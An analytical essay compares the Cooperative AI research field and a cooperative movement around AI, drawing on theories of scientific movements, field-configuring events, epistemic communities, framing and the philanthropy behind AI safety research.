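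The objection matters for CAIF's grants, which could have helped in several ways. A grant might pay someone to study cooperation who would otherwise have studied something else. It might make the subject look respectable to people who never receive a grant. Or it might only give more computing power to someone already working on cooperation. All three would fit the claim that resources help a movement, but the last would be much less valuable to a donor who wanted to enlarge the field.

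Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win in science when their supporters build networks and alliances, so a good idea is necessary but not enough. He thinks scientists are largely mistaken in their common belief that the best new ideas drive science forward. He gave the example of people who deny climate change, who organised early and succeeded in blocking policies to cut emissions. This shows that a community's growth is weak evidence that its ideas are right.

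### What can a conference change?

*Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms* (Lampel and Meyer, 2008) discusses conferences, contests, trade shows and award ceremonies that shape a whole profession or industry. These events bring people from different backgrounds to one place for a few hours or days. They talk informally face to face, exchange information and try to make sense of their field together. The events also include some ceremony, and people gain contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere.

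The Istanbul conference fits this description closely, down to the documentary and the poetry session. The research field's first workshop fits it badly, because the workshop took place online with pre-recorded talks. The field grew anyway, so meeting in person can't have been essential at the start. CAIF's later retreats and summer schools may have provided the in-person contact that the workshop lacked.

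Lampel and Meyer also distinguish events by their authority. An event has a strong "field mandate" if important people give it formal power over something, or if it has almost no rival in its field. Their examples include the annual meetings of the American Bar Association and the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US government contest for self-driving vehicles. An event with a weak mandate mainly helps people meet, and any influence comes from what they later do in small groups.

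Both communities' events seem to have weak mandates, for different reasons. A workshop inside a large conference such as NeurIPS benefits from its host's prestige and can attract researchers who would never register for a separate meeting on cooperation, but nobody has to accept the organisers' view of what matters. At a free-standing conference like the one in Istanbul, the organisers can design the whole programme and invite people from outside universities. But they have to find their own audience, and no designers of the dominant AI systems came to Istanbul.

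Like the organisers of the DARPA contest, the Concordia Contest's organisers decided what counted as good performance and tested every entry. The contest would have had a stronger mandate if AI companies had felt obliged to report their agents' scores. Most companies' published safety documents include no tests of how agents interact, which suggests that they felt no such obligation.

According to Lampel and Meyer, events in a new field tend to focus on setting standards and agreeing on vocabulary, while events in a mature field reinforce what people already believe. The plan for participants in Bangkok to write a shared glossary fits a field at the early stage.

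Organisers can also lose control of their own event. Lampel and Meyer describe a study of the "Circuit Riders", a loose movement of people who helped American nonprofits with technology. Rob Stuart, a fellow at the Rockefeller Family Fund, held planning meetings from 1998 to win the support of large foundations. These led to a three-day conference at Kykuit, New York, where he meant to launch a national strategy. The foundation officers who attended rejected his leadership and backed Npower, which Lampel and Meyer call a Microsoft subsidiary. The work still became an established field.

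A milder version of this may have happened to the research field in June 2026, when CAIF found larger partners for its $10 million funding call and the agreed terms left out AI that helps people cooperate, a subject CAIF had funded before. But CAIF was one of the partners and may have wanted a narrower call, so the case isn't equivalent to Kykuit. The PCC may face a greater risk as it seeks help from established co-op federations and government bodies, because it has less money of its own to bargain with.

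Researchers recognise a field-configuring event partly by its effects on the field, so they can't easily identify one in advance. They also have more reason to study a conference that changed an industry than one that had little effect. Lampel and Meyer acknowledge that events often fail to do what their organisers intended. To find out how often, someone would have to follow a set of new conferences from the beginning, whether or not they became influential.

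### Experts or activists?

Governments often need advice on subjects their own officials don't understand. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) argues that networks of experts can then shape both what governments want and how they pursue it. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on such networks, he calls a network an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

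| Shared trait | Research field | Cooperative movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Joint welfare, though some members mainly want to prevent extreme suffering or human extinction | Democratic ownership and control |
| **Beliefs about causes** | Agents that each serve their own user well can produce bad results together | Disputed, since some blame AI's owners and others the technology |
| **Standards of evidence** | Proofs and experiments, with some dispute about simple games | No common standard for research, experience and political argument |
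| **Policy project** | IDs for agents, joint testing and incident reports | Support for community-owned AI and a right to refuse AI |

The research field fits Haas's definition better, mainly because its members agree more about causes. Haas puts social movements in a different category, as groups whose members share values but may disagree about what causes the problem. Melissa Terras and Kaya Genç had this kind of disagreement in Istanbul, over the source of AI's harms.

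The field still only partly fits the idea of an epistemic community. Many of its researchers study games or train agents and take no part in policy. Haas would probably call them members of a profession. He says the same of economists in general, but allows that a smaller group, such as the followers of Keynes, can be an epistemic community. By that standard, CAIF's report on multi-agent risks and its later governance memo came from people who are better candidates than the field as a whole.

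Haas also gives a demanding test of whether a group is an epistemic community or an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. If experiments showed that very capable agents reliably avoided conflict without special training or new institutions, researchers who passed the test would stop asking governments for special rules on these conflicts. Stopping would be difficult for an organisation with staff and a budget, and Haas writes that bureaucracies act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. CAIF has said that it may need to rethink its basic understanding of cooperative AI, which is encouraging, but changing direction is easier than admitting that the work is no longer needed.

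The movement does better on this test than might be expected of a movement of its kind. Scholz and Tortorici describe many co-ops that exploited workers or turned into ordinary companies. Because of this evidence, they changed their proposed remedy to hybrid ownership, though they still support co-ops.

The research field's ties to Google make another of Haas's cases relevant. During the debate on the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by a company stood by their conclusions even though these went against its immediate financial interests. The case shows that company researchers can give honest advice that hurts their employer, but not that they usually do. Two of CAIF's trustees have yet to face such a public test over Google's own agents.

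According to Haas, decision-makers often turn to experts only after a crisis has shown them how little they understand. The AI incidents disclosed in August 2026 are a good test of this. If he is right, officials should now be asking for more advice on interacting agents. But he also warns that they may use experts to justify a policy they already wanted, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Officials may therefore invite experts to more meetings without being interested in their ideas.

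A community's influence also depends on its subject. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped to plan the postwar economic order, and Haas concludes from his work that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. This may help to explain why the research field has a plausible claim to have influenced the EU's Code of Practice, while the movement has no comparable claim about AI. Officials can add agent IDs to a list of possible protections without taking wealth from anyone, but a plan to transfer ownership of AI from companies to communities is inherently political, even if the evidence for it is good.

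Haas reports that some critics object to giving specialists more power because it leaves the public with less. The cooperative movement has a similar complaint about AI. A small group of researchers may know the most about how agents collude, but customers and workers have an equal interest in the rules that follow.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of an epistemic community had changed little since Haas's journal issue and that most studies looked only at groups of scientists, usually in single cases. Scientists' influence on policy is therefore better documented than that of other professionals, but this doesn't mean that co-op lawyers or managers couldn't form an epistemic community.

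### Problems, remedies and reasons to join

Theories of framing suit the movement better. EBSCO's reference article *Framing Theory* distinguishes three tasks: identifying a problem (diagnostic framing), proposing a solution (prognostic framing) and persuading people to act (motivational framing). People must be able to understand the resulting frame and relate it to their own lives.

The PCC's account of the problem, that a few companies own AI and decide whom it serves, is easy to follow. Its solution, the Solidarity Stack, is much harder to picture because it extends from mines to payment networks. A housing co-op's manager could agree with the PCC about the problem and still not know what to do next.

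Organisers also use framing against their opponents. According to course material from NPTEL, an Indian online-learning programme, this counter-framing aims to stop an opponent's description from taking hold. The PCC's accusation that Silicon Valley had "co-opted the language" of cooperative AI is an example. Its next conference used the name Solidarity AI instead, which avoids the argument but partly gives up the language the PCC had wanted to reclaim.

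A framing theorist would expect the PCC to attract scholars and activists, who already think about ownership, more easily than ordinary co-ops, which mostly want to use AI well. That fits Austin Robey's impression of who came to Istanbul. But a shortage of money could produce the same pattern, because a professor only has to pay for travel to take part, while a co-op might have to help pay for a data centre. Benford and Snow's *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000) notes that scholars had come to consider framing alongside resources and political opportunity, so both explanations could apply.

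The PCC could separate them by describing a shared data centre to a sample of co-ops, then asking whether they support the idea and whether they would pay £60,000 a year to join. If 80% supported the idea but only 5% would pay, the PCC would need cheaper projects more than better slogans. If only 10% supported it, lack of support would be a bigger problem than money.

### How did the AI safety community grow?

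The wider community concerned with extreme risks from AI is older than Cooperative AI and has received much more money. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) traces it partly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of human-level AI. MIRI turned to the dangers in 2005. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford helped shape the wider community's ideas, although only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research.

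This history fits Frickel and Gross's theory less well than the founding of Cooperative AI does. Some of the most influential early members had little standing among AI researchers, and the community lasted for years on modest donations. Large sums came later, including $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and $330 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy to the field by 2023. This money paid for rapid growth, but it can't explain how the community survived before that.

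Outside events also mattered. Campos and Schiff describe how the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI risk to the attention of the public and politicians. By then the community had researchers, organisations and contacts inside AI companies. This suggests that field-building can achieve less than its supporters sometimes claim, because donors can pay for people to be ready when a subject becomes urgent but can't produce the event that makes it urgent.

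The community also met hostility from some researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by existing systems. The two groups had much in common, and Campos and Schiff consider ethics researchers more natural allies for the community than the AI companies. But some ethics researchers thought fears of extinction were exaggerated or even pseudoscientific, while some safety researchers thought present harms were minor compared with extinction. Competition for money and attention made the quarrel worse.

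The two Cooperative AI communities have had no such public quarrel, probably because they have had little contact. Campos and Schiff cite research in which coalitions depend on social ties, a shared ideology, political opportunities and spare resources. The research field and the movement have few ties and different views of the main problem, so their separation fits these findings. A joint project would create some ties, but it wouldn't settle whether to start with how agents behave or with who owns them.

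A movement with many members can also do things that experts can't. Campos and Schiff give the example of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with little money who threatened companies such as Revlon and McDonald's with bad publicity while talking to their employees about specific changes. They also discuss the radical flank effect, in which activists with extreme demands make companies more willing to deal with moderate ones, though the effect can also harm the moderates.

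The co-op federations have enough members to pressure AI companies, and the movement has both radicals, such as Tortorici, and moderates, such as Giuseppe Guerini of the International Cooperative Alliance's European branch. So far they have argued mostly with each other. A radical flank effect would occur if Tortorici's criticism led an AI company to offer Guerini better terms for co-ops, but there is no sign of this yet.

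### Does philanthropy speed up research or narrow it?

Philanthropists who build a field pay for its courses, meetings and jobs as well as individual studies. The best argument for doing so is that a new subject can't get started without this support, because students can't specialise in a subject no one teaches and universities don't hire teachers when there are no specialists. Campos and Schiff describe how AI safety funders paid for online courses, conferences, fellowships and independent researchers before universities offered an established route into the subject. Large and steady funding let the field grow in many directions.

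Critics reply that a field with few donors tends to adopt the donors' opinions. Campos and Schiff say that Open Philanthropy's money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, and they report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". This can happen without bad intent. Haas cites scholars who argue that funding agencies' existing inclinations and career prospects both affect what researchers choose to study. For example, a student who sees grants going to research on collusion has a good reason to take an interest in the topic.

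Donors also find it hard to discover their mistakes. The disasters that AI safety funders fear are rare or have never happened, so the funders must rely on indirect signs of success. Campos and Schiff give two examples:

- Lightcone Infrastructure, an important organisation in the community, closed one of its main programmes because it had serious doubts about whether the programme had done more good than harm.
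- Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say this helped to speed up dangerous technology, while defenders say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

CAIF's problem is smaller, because researchers can watch agents fail to cooperate in a laboratory and try again. They get much less feedback on whether their results matter outside the laboratory.

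Both sides can be right, because the same grants can enlarge a field and draw researchers away from some of its questions. Suppose 20 researchers are spread evenly over ten questions, and a donor's money attracts another 20. If 30 of the 40 now work on the donor's two favourite questions, the field has doubled, but the number working on the other eight has fallen from 16 to 10. Someone who counts papers will see rapid progress even while researchers on those eight questions see colleagues leaving.

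The value of the extra work also depends on what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff explain that if ten other teams are pursuing the same idea as a grant-holder, they might have found her results anyway, so the grant achieved less than her papers suggest. This is a reason to fund neglected subjects, which was part of the case for CAIF. That case weakens as companies and governments take up multi-agent safety for their own reasons.

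The argument for speed in Cooperative AI was stronger at the beginning, when the subject had few specialist funders and CAIF's grants covered fields as different as psychology and social choice. The danger of narrowing has since grown because CAIF and its partners have made their calls more restrictive. A restrictive call does little harm only if researchers can fund the excluded subjects elsewhere, which is least likely in a small field.

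CAIF could reduce the danger without giving up much by reserving a tenth of each budget for good proposals outside its priorities. It could also ask rejected applicants two years later whether they had found other funding. If most had dropped their projects, the critics would have a strong case.

### Why can't two cases confirm a theory?

Both communities are still active, and studying only survivors can be badly misleading. Suppose 80 new research communities have survived for ten years, and 60 of them had a rich donor at the start. That seems to show that donors help. But the same 80 survivors could have come from either of these situations:

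| | Started with a donor | Survived | Started without a donor | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Donors help** | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| **Donors make no difference** | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

Only evidence from communities that disappeared can show which situation is real, so Frickel and Gross illustrated their theory with failures as well as successes.

The cases also can't easily refute these theories. Frickel and Gross say only that each condition makes success more likely, so a movement that lasts without much money doesn't prove them wrong. Comparing the research field directly with the movement doesn't help either, because they differ in subject, members and aims as well as money. If the better-funded one turns out to have more influence, any of these differences could be the reason.

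Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn little from case studies alone about the wider conditions behind intellectual movements, and that he wanted them to compare disciplines, countries and types of institution. He was also interested in whether new fields appear in waves, and pointed to social psychology and criminology in the 1930s and to degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If fields do appear in waves, their founders may owe some of their success to starting at a good time.

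The NeurIPS workshops would be a practical place to begin. A researcher could list every workshop from 2018 to 2021 whose organisers proposed a new field, including the one on Cooperative AI, and record who the organisers were, whether they had a dedicated donor and how they described their subject. The researcher could then check which fields still had regular meetings and new papers five years later. Two people should code the list separately, because it isn't always obvious whether a workshop proposes a field or only covers a topic. Frickel said that identifying and classifying movements consistently was the main difficulty in his own plans for such a study.
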